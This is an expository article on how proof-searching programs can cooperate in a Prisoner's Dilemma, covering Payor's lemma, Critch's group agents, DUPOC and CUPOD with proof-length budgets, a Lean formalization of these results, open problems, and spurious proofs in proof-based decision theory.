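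Payor had a different complaint about "if I cooperate". The argument for two rewritten programs needs the step from A to □A, which fails if the first program might cooperate without a proof, for some reason that PA can't verify. Payor thought this possibility shouldn't matter when the program is in fact cooperating for a reason that PA can verify.

The remedy is for the first program to search for a proof of □A → B, which means "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". Against a FairBot, this statement restates the opponent's code, so PA proves it and the first program cooperates. PA also proves that the first program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too. Payor calls this the cleanest two-agent construction he knows.

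### Payor's lemma

The same idea works for any statement x, including one about a whole group. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) credits the following lemma to James Payor:

> If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and call the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that everyone cooperates if there is a proof that they will. A group might not be trustworthy, since some members might ignore the proof. The lemma assumes that everyone will cooperate if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy. It concludes that everyone cooperates, and that PA can prove it.

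| Line | PA proves | Reason | For the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Logic alone | If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distribution, from line 1 | If the group can prove that everyone cooperates, it can prove that it is trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The lemma's assumption | If the group can prove that it is trustworthy, everyone cooperates. |
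| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from line 4 | The group can prove that it is trustworthy. |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 | Everyone cooperates. |

Line 1 holds because a true statement follows from anything. Line 4 is the condition for Löb's theorem, so applying the theorem would finish the proof immediately. Payor's proof instead uses the assumption again, which applies because the group has just proved that it is trustworthy.

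A reader of Critch's post gave another proof using possible worlds, which can be read as the levels that determine matches between modal agents. Suppose x is false at some level. By the assumption, □(□x → x) is also false there, so at some lower level □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at this second level, the same reasoning gives a third, lower level where x is false. But □x is true at the second level, so x is true at every level below it. This contradiction, reached only two levels below the first, shows that x is true at every level.

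Calling □x → x "trustworthy" makes the condition sound better than it is. If x is "everyone defects" and each member of a group defects when it finds a proof of □x → x, they will all defect, just as two CupodBots do.

### Cooperation in a group of three

Critch used the lemma to prove that three agents cooperate even if each searches for proofs in a different system, provided that all three systems include PA. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the statements that the first, second and third agents cooperate, and let E be the statement that all three do. Write □¹P for "the first agent's system proves P", and likewise for the others, and ■P for "all three systems prove P". The agents' code guarantees that:

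> □¹(■E → E) → A₁
>
> □²(■E → E) → A₂
>
> □³(■E → E) → A₃

Each agent cooperates if it proves that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if all three systems prove E, then E is true (■E → E). If all three agents prove this, all three cooperate, which is what E means. PA can verify this from the agents' code, so it proves ■(■E → E) → E. This is the assumption of Payor's lemma, with ■ in place of □ and E in place of x. The lemma applies because ■ obeys necessitation and distribution, as each of the three systems does. PA therefore proves E, and all three agents cooperate.

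FairBot needs a proof that its opponent will cooperate, while each of Critch's agents needs only a proof of a conditional statement about the whole group, including itself. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) likens this to an assurance contract, in which donors pledge money that a project collects only if enough others pledge too. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets its funding.

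Payor describes two other ways to organize a group. In one, each of three agents cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, the other two cooperate". Suppose that the third agent's cooperation is provable. The first two then only need to prove things about each other. If the first agent's cooperation is provable, the second agent's condition holds, so it cooperates. That gives the first agent the proof it needs, and both cooperate. PA therefore proves "if the third agent's cooperation is provable, the first two cooperate", which is what the third agent needs, so all three cooperate. The argument extends to larger groups by adding one agent at a time, although Payor concedes that it isn't the easiest thing to see.

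The other design gives the decision to a shared process, X. Every agent cooperates if it proves that X activates, and X activates if it proves "if my activation is provable, everyone cooperates". PA can prove that statement directly from the agents' code, so X activates and everyone cooperates. Payor compares X to a trusted leader. The logic is simpler than when every agent does its own checking, but the group is open to manipulation if the leader's checking is unreliable, so Payor doesn't clearly prefer this design.

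### How much shorter the proofs are

Critch estimates that Payor's lemma cuts a proof of group cooperation to about a third of its length, from around eighteen lines of logic to six. The longer proof first establishes Löb's theorem. A textbook derivation of that theorem takes twelve lines, so the exact ratio depends on how one divides the steps.

Critch measured proof length in lines, but an agent's search would have to find every character of the formal proof. One line that uses necessitation stands for a long formal proof in PA that another proof is valid. The reduction for an actual search could therefore be more or less than threefold.

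People may also find the shorter proof easier to follow. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conceded that the usual argument for cooperation between two copies of DUPOC was somewhat unsatisfying, because its self-referential sentence is hard to relate to anything the agents do. They wanted an argument that institutions could use, so they drafted a "cooperative affidavit", a prediction that two organizations that have inspected each other's policies, culture and staff will both cooperate. Members of each organization can read the affidavit and see that the other organization's policies will lead it to act on the prediction, so both cooperate. Unlike a contract, the affidavit has no means of enforcement. It works only if each organization already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will.

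The proof of Payor's lemma introduces no self-referential sentence, but each of Critch's agents still runs code that refers to its own move.

### What each result assumes

| | Löb's theorem | Payor's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| PA must prove | □x → x | □(□x → x) → x |
| Facts about □ used | Necessitation, distribution, internal necessitation | Necessitation and a weak form of distribution |
| Special self-referential sentence | Yes | No |
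| Agents whose code directly meets the condition | FairBots | Critch's group agents |

*Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) presents Löb's theorem as a straightforward extension of Gödel's second theorem, whose proof also needs all three facts about □. The proof of Payor's lemma, by contrast, never uses internal necessitation, the principle that □P implies □□P, as a reader of *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (Demski 2023) observed. Demski showed that line 2 also needs only a weak form of distribution, the rule that if PA proves P → Q, then it proves □P → □Q. This matters for agents that hold beliefs with some probability, because the weak form is more plausible for such beliefs than full distribution.

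Inside PA, however, the lemma applies to exactly the same statements as Löb's theorem. Lines 1 to 4 show that any x that meets Payor's condition also meets Löb's. The converse holds because PA can carry out the proof of Löb's theorem, and so proves that □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x. In the discussion of Critch's post, a reader derived a similar result, that the program that searches for a proof of □A → B cooperates exactly when PA proves B, just as FairBot does. With unlimited proofs in a single system, then, these agents cooperate under the same conditions as their FairBot counterparts, though by a different proof.

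Payor came to suspect that the new constructions were closer to Löb's theorem than they looked, because a similar construction can be used to prove the theorem. Assume that PA proves □P → P, and let X be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to □(X → P). If X is true, then PA proves X → P. PA also proves X, because X is equivalent to the existence of that proof, which PA can verify. PA therefore proves P, and by the assumption P is true. This argument is a proof of X → P, so X is true and provable, and P follows. In a later note, Payor wrote that the new constructions did seem better founded than those based on Löb's theorem, but that he had no good explanation for why.

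### Cooperating because no argument exists

One commenter on Critch's post noticed that, oddly, the agents' rule would make an agent cooperate if it could prove that no proof of everyone's cooperation exists. The statement "if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does" is true if there is no such proof, so the agent would have proved that the group is trustworthy. Another reader called this property selfless and self-destructive, and asked why any agent would adopt it.

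One participant replied that the situation can't arise, because PA can't prove that a statement is unprovable without also proving its own consistency. They called the implication a "poor man's counterfactual", a stand-in for what would happen if the agent cooperated. They thought the construction may work only because "two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out", but that the underlying idea of cooperating when that leads to a good outcome is sound.

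That answer is correct for agents that share one system and consider proofs of every length. Payor acknowledges that the second condition is unrealistic, since agents have limited time to reason about each other. A system can prove that a statement has no proof below a given length, so agents that limit the length of the proofs they consider need a separate argument.

### Agents whose proof systems differ in strength

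Demski argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because small differences between the agents' proof systems can determine whether they cooperate, even when an agent is almost certain that both systems are sound. The criticism mainly concerns agents that use proofs to search for the best available action. It doesn't apply to two simple FairBots, which cooperate as long as both systems include PA.

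PrudentBot can fail to cooperate with a FairBot whose proof system is slightly stronger than usual. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can't prove this about a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, just as PA can't prove it about an ordinary FairBot, which searches in PA. So PrudentBot defects, FairBot does too, and both get 0 instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. They cooperate again if PrudentBot runs this check in PA+2.

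Critch's three agents avoid this difficulty because their proof of cooperation uses only what all three systems share. But they can be exploited if the systems differ in strength. Suppose the first agent searches in PA+1, its rule assumes that the other two search in PA, and the second agent is really DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it proves that E is false. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and hence that PA has no proof of E. The first agent can therefore prove that the three systems don't all prove E. This makes "if all three systems prove E, then E" true for the trivial reason that the commenter noticed, so the first agent cooperates and DefectBot exploits it.

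A FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+1 would be safe here, because it would need a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and no sound system contains one. The first agent would also be safe if it searched in PA like the others. By Löb's theorem, PA could then prove that the group is trustworthy only if it also proved that everyone cooperates.

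## Cooperation when the search for proofs is limited

FairBot's unlimited search never ends if there is no proof to find. A cleverer method wouldn't help because, as Critch points out in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof.

To see why, suppose such a program existed, called Decider. It could be used to build another program, Contrary, which runs Decider on the sentence "Contrary prints C", prints D if the answer is yes, and prints C if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, Contrary prints D, so PA has proved something false. If the answer is no, Contrary prints C after a finite calculation. PA can prove the result of any finite calculation by writing out its steps, so the sentence has a proof and Decider was wrong.

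The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, reported that some readers objected to results about agents that no computer could run, and doubted that all of those results would hold for finite computations. Critch (2016) answered with a theorem about programs that limit the length of the proofs they consider. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019). He concluded in a post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness" of the earlier results.

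### DUPOC and CUPOD

DUPOC(k) is FairBot limited to proofs of at most k characters. CUPOD(k), which appeared earlier as CupodBot, has the same limit. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Both programs always halt because there are only finitely many strings to check.

The proof budget can determine the outcome. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1, because its budget is too small for a proof that DefectBot defects. With a large budget, CUPOD defects and gets 0. Whatever its budget, CUPOD never exploits an opponent, since it defects only after proving that the opponent defects.

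Two DUPOCs with tiny budgets defect, because no proof about the opponent fits within the budget and each falls back on its default. Two CUPODs with tiny budgets cooperate for the same reason. With large budgets, the DUPOCs cooperate and the CUPODs defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect, which is true only when budgets are small.

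### Löb's theorem with a proof budget

The ordinary version of Löb's theorem establishes only that a proof exists. DUPOC also needs the proof to fit within its budget, so Critch proved a version that keeps track of length. Let p(k) be any statement about a number k, and let f be an increasing function that a program can compute:

> Suppose PA proves, for every k above some number, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

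For two DUPOCs, p(k) is "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and f(k) is k. The condition holds because DUPOC(k) finds any proof of p(k) that has at most k characters, and then cooperates.

The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system. The system must be able to express every computable function, introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof, and write the number k in roughly log k characters, as decimal notation does (a billion takes ten digits). Finally, for any proof of n characters, the system must have a second proof, of limited length, that the first is valid. Critch and colleagues assume that the second proof's length is at most a fixed multiple of n. In that case f only has to grow faster than log k, as k itself does. If the second proof can be longer than that, f has to grow faster.

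In the argument for two DUPOCs, we suppose that checking a proof takes at most a few hundred times as many characters as the proof itself, and we call a proof "short" if it has at most k/1000 characters.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S(k) that amounts to "if S(k) has a short proof, then DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself".
2. Suppose that S(k) has a short proof. Another proof, a few hundred times as long, verifies it. Together they prove that DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself, in fewer than k characters.
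3. DUPOC(k) considers every proof of that length, so it finds this one and cooperates. So if S(k) has a short proof, DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself. That is what S(k) states, so the argument up to this point is a proof of S(k).
4. This proof covers all large values of k at once, so it has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only the cost of writing k down, about log k characters. Once k is large enough, the result counts as short.
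5. S(k) therefore has a short proof, and by steps 2 and 3 DUPOC(k) finds a proof that its copy cooperates. Both cooperate.

Step 4 is the reason for stating the theorem about a family of budgets. If the general proof takes a million characters, a budget slightly above a billion is enough, because k/1000 is then more than a million. At a budget of a thousand, the proof doesn't fit and the theorem gives no guarantee.

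Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption about checking with a proof for a specific system, PA with a small addition. Their bound is weaker, with verification of a proof of n symbols taking at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is still enough for the theorem, because one can redefine "short" to mean a length that grows far more slowly than k, but cooperation is guaranteed only at much larger budgets. If the general proof again took a million symbols, the bound for checking it would be around 10⁹⁶, and the guarantee would apply only to budgets at least that large. The programs may well cooperate at much smaller budgets, since the theorem shows that a threshold exists without calculating it.

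The threshold is an ordinary whole number, because it comes from adding up the lengths of actual written proofs. Duclaux and colleagues state the theorem explicitly in this form. This rules out an objection raised by Stevens (2016) in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, that the threshold might not be an ordinary number. PA's axioms also hold in "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary whole number. A threshold among those elements would be useless, since no real program has a budget that large.

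### Opponents with other budgets and other code

The two players' budgets, m and n, can differ. Critch proved that the programs cooperate whenever both budgets exceed a single threshold. A proof about the match has to include both numbers, which adds only about log m plus log n characters. This is a problem only when one budget is so large that writing it down takes more characters than the other program's whole budget. Critch's programs therefore receive an extra allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code.

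They also don't need the same code. The theorem covers any two programs for which PA can prove that each cooperates if a proof of the other's cooperation fits within its budget. An opponent's cooperation must therefore be easy to verify. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC will defect against a cooperative program whose code is so convoluted that no proof fits within the budget.

The result also holds for programs that make some random choices. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. When q is at least one half and the budget is large, the probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.9, that probability is at least 0.8, and it is 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

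Critch and colleagues suspect that much the same would happen among agents that don't use formal logic. They say the proof needs a language that can express numbers and computations, a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to reason about such derivations and how much effort they take. They expect highly general reasoners to have all of these. They also recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this can argue, by Löb's theorem, that the cure will work. Their suggestion is plausible, but the theorem covers only agents that use formal proofs, and people often fail to draw conclusions that follow from what they believe.

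### The cost of looking for a proof

Even a short proof can be practically impossible to find by exhaustive search. The search code that Critch and colleagues wrote tries every string of Python's 100 printable characters, starting with the shortest. Checking any one string is quick, but there are 100ᵏ strings of k characters, so the number of strings grows exponentially with the length of the proof. At forty characters there are 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

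It is possible to know how the search ends without running it. Duclaux and colleagues call completing the search computationally impractical, and work out the result of each match by proving what the programs would do. The five-step argument works the same way. It shows that a suitable proof exists within the budget, so an exhaustive search will find one.

Practical programs would need a better way to search for proofs. The theorem depends on which proofs DUPOC considers but not on their order, so a designer can have it check a known proof first. Critch and colleagues point out that if each DUPOC first tries the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, both will finish in a tiny fraction of a second.

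This works only if the designer has a suitable proof in advance. Programs that differ in their details need different proofs, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between the variety of opponents a program can handle and the speed of verification. They expect practical versions to use heuristics from existing proof software.

Reordering also doesn't shorten a search that fails. Against DefectBot, DUPOC still has to try every string before it defects. A time limit would end the search sooner, but the program might then miss a proof that fits within its budget. Step 3 would then require some guarantee that the program reaches the right proof in time.

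### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They judged that the argument from symmetry "isn't quite valid", because swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. For example, if the checker represents text by standard computer codes, C is 67 and D is 68. A proof about 67 may not have a counterpart of the same length about 68, and a difference of one character could determine whether a proof fits within the budget.

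In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They include the axiom in both orders, so that swapping the symbols turns it into another axiom. Neither symbol appears in PA's own axioms, and the rules of logic apply to both in the same way. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof. The new proof is the same length, because they measure length in symbols and each of the two counts as one.

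A sentence about DUPOC has to refer to its code, normally by a single large number. Swapping the action symbols in the sentence would not change that number, so the new sentence would still be about DUPOC rather than CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues instead name each program by a formula that builds its code from a template and the two action symbols. Swapping the symbols in the name of DUPOC(k) then gives the name of CUPOD(k).

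In this setup, DUPOC(k) looks for a proof of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". Swapping the actions turns this sentence into "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", which is exactly what CUPOD(k) is trying to prove. One sentence has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the other does, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

| | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Both searches succeed | C | D |
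| Both searches fail | D | C |

If both proof searches succeeded, DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates when CUPOD in fact defects. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so both searches fail, and DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates.

Most results about these programs hold only when k is above some threshold, but this one holds for every k because the argument doesn't require estimating the length of any proof. However, it relies on the special proof system. Critch and colleagues had left their proof system largely unspecified, and the question remains open for systems that treat C and D differently.

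The argument also relies on equal budgets, since the swap turns DUPOC(m) against CUPOD(n) into CUPOD(m) against DUPOC(n). Unequal budgets can change the outcome. If CUPOD's search fails, a DUPOC with an exponentially larger budget has room to prove that CUPOD cooperates by ruling out every string CUPOD tried. It would then cooperate and get 2. With the smaller budget, it can't prove that CUPOD cooperates, so it defects and gets 3.

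### Proving that a search fails

When CUPOD and DUPOC play with equal budgets, CUPOD cooperates, but DUPOC finds no proof that it will. CUPOD cooperates only because its search fails, and proving that a search failed can take more characters than the search allowed.

It is easier to prove that a search succeeded than that it failed. If a search succeeds, another program can verify the proof it found with a moderate amount of computation. Proving that a search failed means showing that none of an exponential number of strings is a valid proof. PA can always do this by checking the strings one at a time, but the resulting proof is far longer than k. A shorter proof may exist in some cases, but Duclaux and colleagues give a simple example where none fits within k.

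Their AntiBot works like Contrary, but with a limit on proof length. Playing against a copy of itself, AntiBot(k) looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If there were such a proof, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot(k) defects" is true, but every proof of it is longer than k symbols. A longer proof does exist, but it causes no contradiction this time because AntiBot doesn't search that far.

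We can't tell from AntiBot how much longer a proof of failure has to be, and the outcome of some matches, such as DUPOC against CupodTrollBot, depends on that. CupodTrollBot(k) looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC(k) is a different program, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove in at most k symbols that this search fails, and nobody knows whether it can. If it can, both get 2; otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 3 while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

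Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to what they call the bounded consistency problem. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Gödel's theorem prevents PA from proving that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction, but PA can prove Con(n) for each n, since that takes only a finite check. The problem is how long the shortest proof of Con(n) is.

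A contradiction proves everything, so if the system contained a contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols, CupodTrollBot could "prove" that DUPOC is CUPOD, and its search would succeed. Any proof that the search fails therefore also rules out a contradiction of about that length. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC finds the proof it needs, their system can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. To their knowledge, whether it can is an open question.

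*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reports that any proof of Con(n) must have length at least n raised to some fixed positive power, a result that goes back to Harvey Friedman. The argument uses a sentence that says, in effect, "This sentence has no proof of length n or less". Like the statement about AntiBot, it is true and all its proofs are longer than n. Since it follows from Con(n) by a short proof, Con(n) can't have a very short proof either.

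In the other direction, PA has a proof of Con(n) whose length is polynomial in n, far shorter than a proof that checks every string. A proof of n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity. PA can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, though not for all its sentences. It can then prove that the axioms used are true, that the rules preserve truth and that a contradiction is false.

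These bounds are compatible with either outcome for DUPOC and CupodTrollBot. For some systems with finitely many axioms and a convenient extra rule, Pudlák gives an upper bound proportional to n and a lower bound proportional to n/log² n. Even these wouldn't determine the outcome, because DUPOC can't find a proof twice as long as its budget. The outcome may therefore depend on details such as how the system measures length, whereas two DUPOCs cooperate at large budgets regardless of them.

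If the polynomial bound carries over to the way Duclaux and colleagues measure proofs, a DUPOC whose budget is sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's will find its proof and cooperate. Unlimited agents such as PrudentBot can switch to a stronger proof system when they need to prove that a search fails, but Duclaux and colleagues observe that agents with budgets can only increase the budget.

However, a larger budget isn't always safer. One of Critch's group agents will cooperate, even with DefectBot, if it can prove that there is no proof of at most n symbols that everyone cooperates. If its own budget is far larger than n, it can prove this when it faces DefectBot, which will then exploit it. If its budget is about n, whether it is safe depends on the bounded consistency problem.

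### Checking the results by computer

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, as the mistake about DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their results in Lean, whose kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof.

Their code for the proof system and the matches contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to develop. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, and language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, because the kernel accepts only steps that follow from the definitions and Lean's three standard axioms.

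The largest part, about 96,000 lines, proves that the system can verify its own proofs with polynomial overhead. Before that part was finished, the code's proofs of the bounded version of Löb's theorem and of the cooperation of two DUPOCs relied on this result as an assumption.

The kernel can't check whether a definition captures what the researchers meant, so a reader who wants to trust the results still has to examine the definitions of proof length, bounded provability and what it means for a program to play an action. Duclaux and colleagues reduce these to a manageable ten definitions.

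The code covers all 78 possible matches among twelve programs, including each program against itself. It proves the outcome of 69 of them. For each of the other nine, it proves how the outcome depends on whether certain proofs fit within the budget.

### What remains open

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems in 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues address four of them. Besides DUPOC's matches with CUPOD and DIMCID, they consider CUPOD against CIMCIC. There are three possible outcomes:

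- If CIMCIC can prove within its budget that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC can't, but CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If neither finds its proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

Finding either proof would require solving the bounded consistency problem, so the question remains open. They also construct a version of PrudentBot with a limited proof search, which Critch and colleagues had asked for, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on the same problem.

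The other six problems vary widely:

- **A different proof of Löb's theorem.** Critch and colleagues wanted a proof that refers to itself as a whole and so doesn't need a special self-referential sentence. In a later post, *Open technical problem*, Critch wrote that he thought this was possible.
- **Evolution.** Under what conditions will a population that contains DUPOCs come to consist entirely of programs that reward easily verified cooperation? Duclaux and colleagues simulated some particular populations, but didn't derive general conditions.
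- **A working DUPOC.** Can two DUPOCs that use heuristic search reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, and how much can their code differ? Critch and colleagues conjectured that they can.
- **A logic of proof lengths.** The logic GL determines the outcome of matches between modal agents with unlimited searches. A version that tracked lengths would extend the method to programs with budgets.
- **Calculating the necessary budget.** Software based on such a logic could report how large a budget each program needs to find the proofs that a given outcome requires.
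- **A game with three actions.** Critch and colleagues add "encroachment", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. They want a program that aims first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches only if it can secure neither.

In the game with three actions, the program should aim for mutual defection only after failing to prove mutual cooperation. To predict the program, an opponent must therefore prove that the program's first search fails, which may not be possible within the opponent's budget.

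## How an agent uses proofs to work out what its own action would change

FairBot and its variants predict what an opponent will do and then follow a fixed rule, without comparing the outcomes of their own possible actions. An agent can also use proofs to make that comparison. It tries to prove what follows from each option, then takes the option with the best proven result.

### Choosing inside a program whose output is fixed

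In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov discusses a version of Newcomb's problem that Slepnev had written as a short program called "world", which takes no input. The program runs the agent's code once to predict its choice, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the answer is "one box". It then runs the same code again to get the agent's actual choice, and outputs the amount the agent collects.

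A program with no input has only one possible output, which follows from its text. Here the text includes the agent's code and the output is the agent's payout. The payout is therefore a mathematical fact, like the thousandth digit of pi, and it is hard to see how the agent's decision could change it.

Nesov concludes that the agent should work out from the code what depends on its choice, and ignore which parts are labeled as the agent or its input. In his first version of the problem, world refers to the agent's code in two places, so one might treat those references as the input to vary. But a programmer could paste the agent's code into both places, and then no part of the text would stand out as the thing to vary. In the second version, a different program makes the prediction. It always gives the same answer as the agent but looks nothing like it. Someone who varied only the visible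 reference to the agent would treat the prediction as fixed and conclude that taking the second box adds $1,000. The third version passes the agent's choice to world as an explicit input, which makes this mistake more tempting although the problem is the same.

The agent can do this because it hasn't yet worked out everything that follows from the code. It usually can't deduce world's output in advance, but its decision settles whether statements such as "the agent takes one box" are true. It can work out what would follow from each such statement and then make one of them true, which also settles the output. Nesov calls this "ambient control" because the agent affects the result wherever something depends on its decision, not only where it acts.

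This is a weaker kind of control than the everyday kind. The output has its value because of how the agent reasons, and a differently written agent would have led to a different value, but the output never changes from one value to another.

### The procedure

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein turn this idea into an algorithm called proof-based updateless decision theory. The agent has a list of actions and a list of possible outcomes ranked from best to worst.

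1. Start with the best outcome. For each action in turn, check whether PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome occurs". If it does, take that action.
2. If no action has such a proof, move to the next-best outcome and repeat.
3. If the list runs out, take the first action.

An ordinary search can never establish that a proof doesn't exist, so the procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop. The agent can use it to check whether a search for a particular proof would stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to build a practical program.

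In Newcomb's problem the best conceivable outcome is $1,001,000. If PA proved that some action led to it, the agent would take that action and get less, so PA would have proved something false. The agent therefore finds no such proof and next looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,000,000. PA proves "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" by substituting "one box" for the agent's answer in both places it appears in the code, so the agent takes one box.

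The agent can account for a predictor without being told where it is. If the prediction comes from a different program, the agent only needs PA to prove that this program gives the same answer as its own. The agent cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself for the same reason. Both players run the same code, so no action can yield 3, and PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 2".

### Playing against FairBot

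FairBot cooperates if it proves, without running the agent's code, that the agent cooperates, so the agent's payoff depends on whether such a proof exists. To establish "if I cooperate, I get 2", the agent has to prove that its cooperation would be provable.

A simplified agent cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, I get 2", and otherwise defects. This is CIMCIC's rule restated in terms of payoffs, and it works for the same reason. The agent cooperates only after finding a proof, and PA can check that proof. FairBot can therefore prove that the agent cooperates, so the agent gets 2.

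The full procedure fails against FairBot because it looks for a payoff of 3 first. Suppose FairBot had a proof that the agent cooperates. PA can check any proof, so it would prove that FairBot has one and therefore cooperates. It would follow that defecting yields 3, and the agent would defect. FairBot would then have proved something false, so if its proof system is sound, no such proof exists. FairBot therefore defects, and the agent gets at most 0. Giving FairBot a stronger system doesn't help, because the argument works for any sound system whose proofs PA can check.

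The simplified agent succeeds because its designer decided in advance that 2 was good enough. In the discussion of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a participant conceded that all their candidate solutions for non-identical programs without an oracle likewise worked only because they "privilege one of the outcomes apriori". The case of players with different payoffs seemed harder still, and the participants had "no foothold at all" on it.

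### How a valid proof can lead to the wrong choice

The procedure compares statements of the form "if I do this, I get that", although the agent will take only one of the actions. For the other actions, the "if" part is false, so the statement is true whatever payoff it mentions. Nesov's answer to this problem is that the agent normally can't prove which actions it won't take, and so can't prove absurd payoffs for them. Sometimes, however, the agent can prove that it won't take an action, and then it can also prove absurd payoffs for that action.

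*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a simple example. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to find no such proof.

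Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof or another of the same form, and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets what it takes.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10 and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
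4. So if P has a proof, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning from the code, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every line is valid and P is true, but P is true only because the agent acts on it. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the error, and neither does experience, since the agent never takes the 10 and sees what happens.

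The example is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the agent takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. They also consider an agent that accepts the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both actions and takes the action with the higher proven payoff. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, since the true payoffs follow from the code in a few lines.

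This protection is fragile. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2012) imagines adding a long calculation to the part of the code that pays out the $10. A genuine proof now has to include the steps of that calculation. A spurious proof can leave them out, because it concerns an action that the agent won't take, and so it may be shorter.

The same post describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate search program, checks them, and acts only on valid ones. But the program looks only for a proof that taking the 5 is best, and ignores the obvious proof for taking the 10. Such a proof exists, by the five steps above, so the agent accepts it and takes the 5. Nesov commented that such a program "can argue you into doing anything at all". An agent whose beliefs are all true can therefore still choose badly, depending on which truths it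 looks for.

### Why randomness is not enough

One response is to make the agent less certain of what it will do. Evidential decision theory already needs some uncertainty because it divides by the probability of each action. An agent that knows it won't take the 10 would have to divide by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that uncertainty is enough. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can calculate what to expect if it goes right, but only for a world in which its circuits are damaged and it does other foolish things. If it goes left only to avoid those outcomes, its reasoning is wrong even though every probability is well defined.

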